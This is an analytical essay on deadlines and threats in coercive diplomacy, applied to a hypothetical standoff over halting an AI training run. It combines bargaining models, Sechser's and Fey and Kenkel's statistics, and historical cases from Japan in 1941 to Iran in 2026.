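K may be lower than it first seems. A limited strike on data centres might set the project back a year, whereas conceding could end it for good and humiliate the government. K would then be smaller than V, and the target would stall regardless of the hazards. The leader could threaten something worse, but it would be less likely to carry out that threat against a nuclear-armed state, which lowers h.

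Impatience also favours stalling, because the target would make a concession now but suffer punishment later. If the target discounts the future at a monthly rate r, the limit becomes 1 + (g + r)/h. A rate of 1% a month raises the limit in the first row only from 3 to 3.12. But a ruler who cares only about losses during his time in office should add his monthly chance of losing power to g. If he expects to last two years on average, the limit in the third row rises from 1 to 1.5.

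### Adding a deadline

Suppose now that the leader sets a deadline T months away and does nothing before then. The target believes that the leader will carry out its threat at the deadline with probability q and will otherwise drop the demand. Just before the deadline, the target expects to lose V by conceding and qK by defying, where K is the loss from punishment, so it concedes if qK > V. If punishment would be twice as damaging as conceding, the target concedes only if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to act.

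Even a target that intends to yield should wait until just before the deadline, because the demand may lapse first. With g = 1/6, the chance that it lapses is 28% for a two-month deadline and 63% for a six-month one. Each extra month reduces the leader's remaining chance of getting the concession by about 15%, but the leader still has to allow time for inspection.

Whether the date helps the leader depends on how the target would have responded to an open-ended demand. In the first row of the table, with K equal to 2V, the target would stall indefinitely, whereas a believable two-month deadline gets the leader its concession 72% of the time. But if K is 4V, the target would have conceded immediately to an open-ended demand, and the same deadline lowers the leader's chance of success from 100% to 72% because it promises the target two months of safety.

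It could avoid this by saying it may act at any time up to day 60. The target would then face the same monthly risk as before and, at K = 4V, would concede at once. But a target that might be attacked on any day also has more reason to strike first.

A deadline weakens further if the target expects it to be extended. In *The Use of Pauses in Coercion*, a study of halts in military campaigns, the US Air Force officer Nemeth (2009) warns that visibly extending a deadline can look like a lack of resolve, as can setting none. She draws on the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued that a break in the pressure gives the target time to restore its forces. Her argument is theoretical, and she did not test it on historical cases. Other writers she cites saw benefits in delay. The historian Paul Gordon Lauren thought that ultimatums raise tension and leave less room to bargain just when governments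 need time to reflect.

In the model, a reputation for granting extensions does the most harm to leaders whose lead is shrinking. Let K be 3V, and suppose the target thinks there is a 10% chance of punishment on day 60 and otherwise expects a final, fully credible deadline on day 120. If the lead is closing at g = 1/6, the target can let day 60 pass and plan to concede on day 119. Its expected loss is 0.3V from the risk of punishment plus about 0.65V from the likely concession, slightly less than its loss from conceding on day 59. If the lead is steady (g = 0), the expected loss from the same plan is 1.2V, so the target concedes before day 60.

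### Whether the leader would act on time

How firmly the target believes a deadline depends partly on the leader's interest in acting. A leader whose advantage is shrinking has a stronger motive for preventive war, but its target also has the most to gain from delay.

Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the leader and a strike is worth 4, because a strike risks retaliation and only delays the project. A lapsed demand is worth nothing. On day 60 the leader must either strike or grant two more months. If its lead is closing at g = 1/6, there is a 28% chance that it will lose its leverage during the extension, so it should extend only if it thinks the target is at least 26% likely to concede in that time. If its lead isn't closing, any chance of a concession justifies the extension. The target should therefore take a deadline more seriously when the leader is losing its lead.

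A target that is catching up would gain a lot from delay, but a short deadline limits that gain, and the deadline is credible because the leader is in a hurry. A target that is falling behind gains less from each month of delay but can expect to delay for longer.

All this assumes that the leader would gain something from a strike. If the leader expects nuclear retaliation, a strike may leave it far worse off, and then it won't act on the date, however quickly its lead is closing. The target might still concede because of the small chance that the leader miscalculates or loses control of events. If K were 100 times V, a 1% chance would be enough. But the leader runs the same risk, so this model can't predict which side will give way either.

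A leader with a growing lead might do better to penalize delay than to set a date. Suppose a chip embargo costs the target m for each month of delay. Stalling is then worthwhile only if hK + m is less than (h + g)V. If K = 2V, the target in the slow standoff in the table's last row concedes once m exceeds 1% of V. In the first row, m has to exceed about 8% of V. The growth of the lead has a similar effect if it worsens both the punishment and the terms on offer by a fraction k each month, because k is then subtracted from g. In the last row, a k of 1% lowers the limit from 3 to 2, and a k of 2% lowers it to 1.

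This works only if conceding early secures today's terms, which the commitment problem makes hard for the leader to promise.

### Why agreements come at the last minute

The stalling model treats the leader's behaviour as a matter of chance. In a war of attrition, which economists and biologists have studied since the 1970s, both sides choose how long to hold out. Suppose each side loses 1 for every month of a standoff and the winner gets a prize worth 12. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the opponent has at least a 1/12 chance of giving up in that month. In the equilibrium where neither side knows when the other will quit, each gives up at exactly that rate. The standoff lasts six months on average, so each side expects to lose 6 by waiting and to win 6 from its even chance at the prize. On average, the two sides' combined losses equal the full value of the prize.

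A deadline can make both sides more stubborn in this game. If they expect a compromise at the deadline that splits the prize equally, waiting for it is worth 6 minus their losses from holding out until then, so neither side gives up in the last six months. A leader that sets a 60-day deadline and signals that it would settle for a partial pause should expect no concession before day 60.

Economists have also found reasons for late agreement when neither side is hiding anything. Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment*, assumed that a party that rejects an offer can't later accept a worse one. In a two-round version, the parties split 100, and a coin toss before each round decides who proposes. If one side offers 50 in the first round and the other refuses, 50 becomes the refuser's minimum. In the last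 round, the refuser has an even chance of proposing and taking everything, and otherwise gets 50, so refusing is worth 75 on average. If each side values next round's money at 90% of today's, refusing is worth 67.5 now, which is still more than the 50 offered. The proposer would have to offer about 82 to settle early, so it offers nothing and waits for the final round.

The assumption suits public diplomacy. A leader that has turned down a six-month pause in front of its voters would struggle to accept a three-month one, so the target would be wise to save its six-month offer for day 59. In the two-round example, the parties settle early only if they value a payoff in the next round at less than about 76% of the same payoff now. Most governments are surely more patient than that over 60 days.

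Waiting for day 59 is risky if messages take time. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (1993), Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove studied two parties who take turns making offers, each of which takes a random time to arrive. Each party can also hold back its offer, and does so early in the talks, because an offer that arrives just before the deadline leaves the other side no time for a counteroffer. Offers and rejections follow, and any agreement comes late. Sometimes time runs out, although both parties know that a deal would have been better. In a dispute over a training run, a late offer would need translation, approval by several ministries and probably a technical check that the proposed limit is verifiable. Day 59 may be too late for that, in which case a leader with a fixed date would have to punish a target that was trying to settle.

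Private information is another reason for delay. William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2013), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, modelled a seller who repeatedly offers a price to a buyer without knowing how much the buyer values the goods. The seller can't commit to holding its price. Some buyers accept early, and a cluster accept at the deadline. When the consequences of not agreeing are worse, more buyers reach agreement, but a larger share of them do so at the deadline.

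In the AI case, the leader corresponds to the seller and the concession to the price. A target that could stop its project with little loss would settle early, while one that valued its project more would hold out for a smaller demand. A harsher threat would then bring more settlements, but also more days on which the leader saw no progress and had to decide whether the target was bluffing. In Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model, a failed negotiation leaves the parties with a fallback whose value they know. Two nuclear powers would not know the value of theirs, and a leader that mistook a target waiting to settle for one refusing to could start the war that both had meant to avoid. Experimenters have looked for the same last-minute rush to settle in laboratory bargaining, where missing the deadline costs only money.

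## Statistics of past threats and preventive attacks

The bargaining models don't show how often real targets give way, but political scientists have counted how past threats ended. Sechser's dataset of 210 threats is the most useful here because it includes only cases with an explicit demand for change. Most earlier researchers used two datasets, one of militarized disputes and one of international crises, that also contain airspace violations, border skirmishes and surprise attacks in which nobody demanded anything. Only about 7% of the disputes and 27% of the crises since 1918 correspond to a threat on Sechser's list.

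His counting rules affect the results. He left out cases in which a state seized land first and then told the owner to accept it, since the owner could comply by doing nothing. He also left out threats between states already at war. Each new threat of force starts a new case, so British and French pressure on Germany over reparations counts as several cases, while a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts as one. He kept probable bluffs, because a bluff is often obvious only in hindsight.

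In his comparisons, he counted a threat as successful if the target met the main substance of the demand without being forced to. Of the threats, 87, or 41%, succeeded. The 1990 threat against Iraq counts as a failure because Saddam Hussein refused and foreign armies had to drive his troops out of Kuwait. The American threat to Iran over the embassy hostages also counts as a failure, although Iran released them in 1981, after the threat had faded. The success rate therefore doesn't distinguish a target that delays until the demand lapses from one that openly refuses. The dataset doesn't record deadlines or how long targets took to answer.

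| Sechser's threats, 1918–2001 | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41% |
| Coercing state had higher military spending | 163 | 36% |
| Coercing state had lower military spending | 47 | 60% |
| Nuclear-armed state against a state without nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other threats | 177 | 46% |
| Coercing state mobilized or staged manoeuvres | 162 | 50% |
| No such show of force | 48 | 13% |
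| Democracy made the threat | 65 | 40% |
| Another type of government made the threat | 145 | 42% |

Threats with a show of force succeeded four times as often as those without one. Governments that move troops are probably also more willing to fight, which may explain some of the difference. Democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other governments' threats, although some theorists expect them to be more believable because voters punish leaders who back down. This slightly weakens the case that an elected government can persuade a rival by setting a public deadline.

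Sechser compared his 41% success rate for compellent threats with the 59% and 50% that two studies found for deterrence. He regarded the gap as only tentative support for Schelling's view that compellence is harder, because governments may use the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

### Threats with and without a deadline

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, compared crises with and without an ultimatum among 406 international crises from 1918 to 2007, excluding those between states already at war. They read the case descriptions and counted an ultimatum when a state or organization made a specific demand, backed it with an open or implied threat of force, and set a deadline. War broke out in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14%).

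They then controlled for other differences between the crises, including the issue at stake, the involvement of major powers, how unequal the opponents were and the distance between them. Ultimata still had no statistically clear effect on war, but the uncertainty is large. If a crisis without an ultimatum had a 14% chance of war, their estimate would be compatible with a chance of about 4% to 18% for a similar crisis with one. They also found no clear difference in how satisfied the parties were with the outcome, which they used as a rough measure of the terms.

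This result counts against the fear that deadlines are especially likely to start wars. It doesn't show whether a deadline makes a target more likely to give way, because a crisis without war may have ended in full compliance, a compromise or a withdrawn demand.

Fey and Kenkel explain the result with a theorem. Suppose that only the target knows how strong it is. However elaborate the talks are, all targets that settle must get the same terms, because otherwise those offered worse terms would imitate those offered better ones. The talks then end as a single offer would, with weaker targets accepting and stronger ones fighting. A state that could choose how to bargain would do best to issue an ultimatum or use another procedure with the same result. If governments choose well, crises with and without ultimatums should carry the same risk of war. Fey and Kenkel point out that adding a deadline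 to a particular crisis could still make a difference.

The theorem assumes that bargaining doesn't affect what each side could win by fighting. That assumption fails in the 60-day example because the balance of AI capability may move while the two governments talk. The finding that agreement or war comes immediately also depends on delay being costly. The paper mentions a model in which both sides keep what they have until they agree, and settlements can come late. That model fits a target whose training run continues during the talks.

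The ultimata in Tim Sweijs's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (2023) all have deadlines, and nearly half brought compliance, a slightly higher share than among Sechser's threats. The difference is too small, and the two researchers' rules too different, to attribute it to the deadlines. Some governments also issue ultimata without wanting the other side to comply. Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject theirs in July 1914. Sweijs distinguishes four types of ultimatum, the dictate, the conditional war declaration, the bluff and the brinkmanship ultimatum, but a single success rate combines them all.

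In an interview that HCSS posted in 2017, Sweijs said that the state issuing the ultimatum eventually got its way in nine out of ten of the 86 cases he had collected by then. Half the targets had refused at first, so the coercing state must have got its way in about 80% of those refusals, by force or other coercive measures. One exception was the Netherlands, which followed its ultimata to Indonesian nationalists in the 1940s with military action and still lost the colony, partly because other countries supported the Indonesians. An AI leader facing a nuclear-armed target could not count on winning after a refusal, so the half of targets that complied without first refusing are a better guide to its prospects than the overall success rate.

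### Why stronger states fail more often

Wealthy and nuclear-armed states did worse in Sechser's table than weaker ones, which is odd if power makes threats work. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers a reputational explanation. A target that gives way may look easy to push around and invite further demands, so it loses more by conceding than the thing it hands over. In his formal model, even a target worried about its reputation will concede if the coercing state recognizes this additional loss and makes up for it by demanding less or offering something in return. Sechser argued that strong states are prone to misjudge the loss.

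Suppose the leader demands something worth 30 to the target, and the target would lose 50 on average by refusing. If this were the last demand, the target would concede. But if it thinks conceding would bring a second demand for 30 with 80% probability, it expects to lose 30 + 24 = 54 by conceding, so it refuses. A leader that thinks it has only a 50% chance of making a second demand would calculate that loss as 45 and be surprised by the refusal. The target would have conceded if the leader had asked for 25 or paid it 5.

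A growing AI lead would make this harder. If the target expected the second demand to be worth 60 because the leader would be much stronger by then, the leader would have to pay more than 28 for a concession worth 30. The fear of further demands and the commitment problem would then both make agreement harder.

Two differences in the table fit this theory. The gap is 24 percentage points between states with lower and higher military spending, and 28 points between threats without and with a nuclear advantage. Sechser described both as consistent with his argument, but warned that simple comparisons like these can't replace an analysis that allows for other differences. The nuclear figure also rests on only 6 successes in 33 threats. By a standard calculation, a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 34% would fit that record. Sechser thought the coercing state could plausibly have been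 hinting at nuclear weapons in only one of the six, the Soviet threat to France during the 1956 Suez crisis. He also cited a study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal which found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

Governments choose when to make threats, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a strong state loses little when a threat fails, so it threatens whenever it has at least a 20% chance of success. A weak state would suffer badly if a threat failed, so it threatens only when its chance is at least 60%. Suppose also that the weak state's chance is spread evenly between 0% and 90% across disputes, and that the strong state's is always 10 points higher. The weak state will then succeed in 75% of the threats it makes and the strong state in only 60%, even though the strong state would be more likely to succeed in any given dispute.

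If the pattern comes from which threats governments choose to make, a larger AI lead would still help in any given dispute. If Sechser is right about reputation, a larger lead could make the same demand harder to win unless the leader also offered compensation. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they leave out threats that governments considered but didn't make.

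### Do expected shifts in power lead to war?

The theory of preventive war is hard to test with statistics because it concerns what governments expect, while statistics usually record what happened. If a state attacks a growing rival and stops its growth, later figures will show no shift in power, and the war will look like evidence against the theory. The figures can also mislead when a rival stagnates unexpectedly, since governments may have feared growth that never came.

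In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to predict future power and used its predictions as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. For each pair of states, an increase in one state's expected future chance of winning a war raised the probability that the other would start a war against it. This supports the part of preventive war theory that is hardest to test, the effect of expectations, and it suggests that a target closing the gap in AI would run a greater risk of attack than one whose position was stable.

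War between any two states in a given year is very rare, so a large relative increase in the risk can still leave it small. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, tripling it would make it 3 in 10,000. The predictions are also the researchers' own, and the leaders may have expected something else. A state that expects to grow stronger might also provoke its neighbours by behaving more boldly.

A state that knows its rival would notice a military build-up and attack has a reason not to begin one. The data may therefore also be missing the build-ups most likely to provoke a war.

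Hidden programmes are different because a state may strike without proof that one exists. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival secretly completed a decisive weapons programme, and 20 by launching a preventive strike. It will strike if it thinks the programme is more than 20% likely to exist. If rivals had programmes more often than that, it would always strike, and having one would be pointless. If they had them less often, it would never strike, and starting one would be safe. When a strike hurts a state with a programme more than one without, the balance lies at 20%, so four out of five strikes made on suspicion would hit a state with no programme. If the attacker lost only 5 by striking, 19 out of 20 such strikes would be mistaken. Preventive attacks that are more effective and less damaging to the attacker would thus cause more mistaken wars.

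Satellite images clearly show data centres and power lines, but not the abilities of the models running inside them. The leader might therefore attack a target that had already obeyed a demand to stop training, especially if it expected to lose little from a cyberattack. Nuclear retaliation raises the expected losses from striking, and once these exceed 100, the fearful state won't strike even with proof.

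### Private threats and nuclear rivals

Sechser excluded unstated demands, because a target might fail to comply with one simply by misunderstanding it. More than 90% of his cases appeared in newspapers or other public sources at the time, so the data probably miss governments that received a demand privately and quietly met it. Adding 40 such successes would raise the success rate from 41% to 51%, although adding private threats that failed would lower it again. This matters for AI because a government could slow a training project without announcing it and so avoid much of the humiliation of giving in publicly.

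Most of the recorded threats were also between unequal states. Because some threats came from coalitions, Sechser counts pairs of coercing state and target. The target was a minor power in 206 of the 242 pairs. Only 20 pairs consist of two major powers, and many of those predate nuclear weapons. Both sides had nuclear weapons in three of the major-power examples he names: the Soviet threat to Britain in 1956 and the American threats to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and over the Cuban port of Cienfuegos in 1970. Even if all three had succeeded, a true success rate of 50% would produce that result one time in eight.

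The dataset would also be poorly suited to studying a lead that changed quickly, because it records the year in which each threat began but not the month or the order of offers and replies. If one side's capability doubled between a demand in March and an answer in September, as some forecasts of an intelligence explosion would allow, the whole episode would appear as a single row.

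## Five historical cases in which time favoured one side

Sechser's dataset has one row per threat, but historians can often follow a crisis day by day and see what each government expected from waiting. In each of the five cases below, at least one government believed that delay would strengthen or weaken it. Because time mattered in all five, the cases can't show how often such beliefs lead to war. Two nuclear-armed states faced each other only in the Cuban crisis and at the end of the Cold War.

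### Japan, 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets. By August Japan could no longer buy American oil, which had made up about four-fifths of its oil imports. To get the trade back, Japan would have had to leave Indochina and, as Washington spelled out in a note of 26 November, China as well, but the Americans set no deadline.

Japan's leaders could estimate how quickly their position was weakening. In October 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour, and planners expected the country's reserves to last about two years. Meanwhile, American shipyards were building the much larger fleet that Congress had ordered in 1940. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

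Japan's leaders responded by setting deadlines for their own diplomacy. On 6 September they agreed to decide on war if the talks in Washington showed no promise by early October. That date passed, Prime Minister Konoe resigned, and Hideki Tojo's new government reviewed the question. On 5 November it gave the diplomats until the end of the month. Foreign Minister Togo told his ambassador to get a signed agreement by 25 November, then extended the date to the 29th, after which, he wrote, things would happen automatically. The carriers sailed on 26 November, while the talks continued, and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

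Tokyo told its diplomats to keep these deadlines secret, although American codebreakers read the telegrams. It based the dates on its fuel reserves, the winter weather and the navy's timetable, so they committed Japan without serving as an ultimatum or putting any pressure on the United States.

On 27 November, by contrast, the heads of the American army and navy, George Marshall and Harold Stark, advised President Roosevelt that the most essential thing was to gain time, because they were still reinforcing the Philippines. Secretary of State Cordell Hull had drafted a three-month truce with limited oil sales, but he dropped it.

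The condition for preventive war explains why a weaker state might attack. Suppose Japan had only a 25% chance of winning in 1941 and would soon have none, valued each round's prize at 90% of the previous one, and expected war to cost it one round's prize. Fighting would be worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and waiting at most 1, so it would fight. If it expected war to cost twice as much, fighting would be worth only 0.5 and it would wait. The decision depended on a low estimate of the cost of war. Nagano told his colleagues that he could fight for two years but couldn't foresee what would follow, and many planners hoped that the Americans would tire of the war and settle.

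Historians disagree about how deliberately Washington put Japan in this position. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that officials turned Roosevelt's freeze into a complete oil embargo that he hadn't ordered. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt wanted the pressure, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. In *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations, 1941* (1958), Paul Schroeder blamed Washington for insisting on a withdrawal from China when Japan might have agreed to stop advancing southwards.

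Eri Hotta (2013), in *Japan 1941*, put more weight on Tokyo, where leaders who doubted they could win were unwilling to say so. If she is right, the oil and shipping figures made war easier to justify, but a government more open about its doubts could have read the same figures and withdrawn.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba and announced a naval blockade. He set no deadline. The blockade kept out longer-range missiles that were still at sea, but medium-range missiles were already on the island, and Soviet crews kept preparing them while the two governments exchanged letters. By the last weekend of the crisis the CIA judged that all 24 medium-range launchers were operational or nearly so.

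Each day of work on the missile sites made an air strike more dangerous, since more missiles could be fired in reply. The air force's tactical commander told Kennedy on 21 October that even a large strike would probably miss some of them. The missiles' effect on the overall balance is less clear. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said early in the crisis that they didn't change it at all, because the United States already had far more warheads, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the change was substantial.

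Time also helped the United States, which used the week to assemble an invasion force. Both leaders had reason to fear an accident. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia.

That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. By his own account, he said that Washington needed a commitment by the next day to remove the bases, and that the United States would otherwise remove them itself. He called this a statement of fact, not an ultimatum. In return, he offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and said the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept this part secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on the morning of 28 October, Washington time.

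*"One Hell of a Gamble"* (Fursenko and Naftali 1997) uses Soviet records to follow Khrushchev's thinking. On 25 October he was ready to withdraw the missiles in exchange for the pledge not to invade. By 27 October he thought an American attack had become less likely, and he added the demand about Turkey. The loss of the U-2 alarmed him again. This is how a target would behave in the stalling model, asking for more when punishment seems less likely and settling when it seems close. If he thought war would be a hundred times as bad as withdrawal, stalling made sense only while he believed the American demand was at least 99 times as likely to lapse as war was to begin.

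Before Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he would accept Kennedy's terms, so the report can't have caused the decision, though it seems to have hurried his answer. It is also uncertain whether Kennedy would have acted at the deadline. In 1987 his former Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, revealed that Kennedy had prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Kennedy might therefore have extended the deadline if Khrushchev had refused.

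The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence that one-day deadlines work than it first appears. Khrushchev faced a short deadline, the offer of a secret concession and a rising risk of accidental war at the same time, and nobody can separate their effects.

### The United States and China, 1963–64

The United States, the stronger state, had the most to lose from waiting as China prepared its first nuclear test. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the programme and sending covert paramilitary teams against it, and they discussed preventive action with officials from Taiwan (National Security Archive, 2001). *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the American response, which included a huge intelligence effort. Washington never sent Beijing a demand with a threat attached, so this is a case of possible preventive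 war in which the two sides did not bargain.

In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. One American official had raised the idea of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing disguised as a mistake. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) treats this as further evidence that senior officials were interested in attacking, but points out that such an accident would have been hard to stage deep inside China.

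Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. Gordon Chang, Burr and Richelson read the instruction to Harriman as an attempt to discuss joint action, by military means if necessary. Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific plan in mind and wasn't pressing for a strike. The wording of the instruction fits either reading.

State Department officials meanwhile doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much. An October 1963 study, described in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), concluded that the bomb need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia. Even intercontinental missiles would not end the "basic asymmetry", since the United States could do far more damage to China than China could do in return. The study predicted the same kinds of trouble as before, such as border wars and support for revolutionary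 movements, and recommended no change in policy. Secretary of State Rusk received it favourably.

The same study found that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, as the National Security Archive reports. Washington could therefore expect to lose some of its freedom to attack China, though it had little wish to do so.

In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. The bomb China tested on 16 October used enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts because they had expected plutonium. A strike based on what they knew might have missed an important part of the programme. A State Department planner had estimated that even a successful strike would delay China by only a few years.

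The slow pace of the change also favoured restraint. China first deployed missiles that could reach the whole continental United States around 1980, more than 15 years after the test. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state with a 60% chance of winning fights only if that chance will fall by about eight percentage points in a single round. Even a large loss spread over 15 years might never reach that threshold in any one round.

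### The Soviet Union, 1985–90

The Soviet Union was both the target of Western pressure and the side that expected to fall behind, which makes it the nearest precedent for a nuclear-armed state losing a technological race. The American journalist Leslie Gelb recalled that Nikolai Ogarkov, then head of the Soviet general staff, told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution. Ogarkov said that American children played with computers while many Soviet offices had none.

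The demands came from several Western governments over many years, and none had a deadline. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to remove its intermediate-range missiles, leave Afghanistan and loosen its hold on Eastern Europe. Moscow stalled at first. It walked out of the missile talks in 1983. After returning, it refused until early 1987 to sign a treaty on those missiles unless the United States limited its missile defence research.

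Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, then gave way on one issue after another. Under the treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Soviet forces left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Moscow let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall that year without sending in its army. In 1990 it accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and West Germany agreed to pay about 12 billion marks, plus an interest-free loan, largely to house and resettle the departing Soviet troops.

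Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, explain this retreat mainly by economics. They argue that changes in how the world's companies organised production put much more pressure on Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s than earlier scholars had thought, and that Soviet leaders' new ideas were largely a response to that pressure. In a separate essay, Wohlforth argues that appeasing the stronger superpower was Moscow's best response to decline. He notes that the costs of using force had already made Soviet leaders reluctant to use it in the Polish crisis of 1980–81.

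Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* presents evidence that Soviet policy began to change before Gorbachev, which suggests that ideas were not the main cause. Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before 1985, and by 1981 Brezhnev and his colleagues had privately given up on using invasion to defend Communist rule in Eastern Europe.

English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth give too little weight to other causes, especially the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Capping a budget is indeed a much smaller step than giving up East Germany. Another general secretary facing the same economic figures might have cut spending, kept the army in place and waited. The hardliners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 wanted a firmer policy. Brooks and Wohlforth later clarified that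 they meant an agreement among political leaders, and only on the need to shrink the military and reduce the costs of empire. It is disputed whether the generals shared that view.

The economic account seems to explain convincingly why Moscow had to change course, and English's objection is strongest on how far Moscow went. A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to settle, but the size of its concessions may depend on who is in charge.

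Moscow could also safely give way because its nuclear forces still protected it. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had argued that missile defence could be overcome cheaply, and Gorbachev dropped the issue as a condition for the missile treaty. He had no reason to think that American technology would soon leave his country defenceless. A state that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless would lack that reassurance.

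### Iran, 2003–2026

Iran is the longest case, and the only one in which an attack followed a publicly known deadline for negotiations. After a secret enrichment plant was exposed, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran in 2003 to suspend enrichment during talks. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later told an Iranian council that technicians had installed equipment at a uranium plant in Isfahan during the talks, and that the calm had helped them finish the plant.

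Foreign critics took this as an admission of stalling. In the speech he was also defending himself against hardliners at home who accused him of conceding too much, so he had a motive to exaggerate. The number of Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, nevertheless grew from about 160 in 2003 to about 19,000 a decade later.

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and for a few years Iran gained little from waiting. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step in May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether in February 2021, according to *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

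In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, demanding a new deal within two months. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear whether the two months began with the letter or with the talks, which didn't start until 12 April. If they began with the letter, the deadline passed in early May and nothing happened.

Iran kept enriching uranium while it negotiated. Its stock enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, was 274.8 kg in the IAEA's February report and 408.6 kg on 17 May, according to Fortune (2025). The IAEA later estimated that the stock was 440.9 kg on 13 June. At a steady rate, Iran would have added roughly 80 kg during the two months of talks, enough for about two bombs if enriched further, by the IAEA's rule of thumb. But it already had enough for several before the talks began, so the two months changed its position less than the growth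 in its stockpile might suggest.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next scheduled round of talks. Trump wrote that day that he had given Iran 60 days and that "Today is day 61", and he offered Tehran a second chance, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump urges Iran to continue negotiations* (2025). On 19 June the White House announced that he would decide within two weeks whether to join the war, and American bombers struck two days later. Iran had been attacked during negotiations and again well before the two weeks were up, so it had little reason to believe it would be safe until a later deadline expired.

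Analysts still disagree about why Israel attacked. Prime Minister Netanyahu claimed that Iran could build a weapon within months, but American intelligence agencies had reported in March that it wasn't building one. Israel also had reason to hurry because Iran could repair the air defences that earlier Israeli strikes had damaged. On this reading, Iran was making progress in enrichment, but Israel had a shrinking opportunity to strike while Iran was unusually exposed. It is also unclear whether Washington was enforcing its own deadline or accepting an ally's decision, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the Israeli action unilateral and Trump later claimed to have been in charge of it.

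The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but they also ended inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. A year later the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that almost all monitoring had been lost and that inspectors could not account for a stockpile of enriched uranium.

#### The second round

In January 2026 Trump gave Iran another deadline, this time in private. "Only they know about the deadline for sure," he told reporters, according to Iran International's *Trump says he directly conveyed deal deadline to Iran*. The two sides were far apart in the talks that followed.

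i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* describes an American demand that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. Iran was reportedly preparing to offer a suspension of most nuclear activity for three to five years and the gradual dilution of its stockpile. Washington also wanted to discuss missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that the president was curious why Iran hadn't "capitulated" under such pressure. "Because we are Iranian," answered Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*.

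On 26 February the Omani mediator reported significant progress and said technical talks would continue in Vienna the following week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at American bases and allies in the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

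More deadlines followed, and Trump extended several of them. On 23 March, hours before his previous deadline expired, he gave Iran five more days to reopen the strait, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 6 April, the day a ten-day deadline was due to expire, Axios' *Iran mediators make last-ditch push for 45-day ceasefire* (2026) reported that a partial deal within two days looked unlikely. The two governments announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April.

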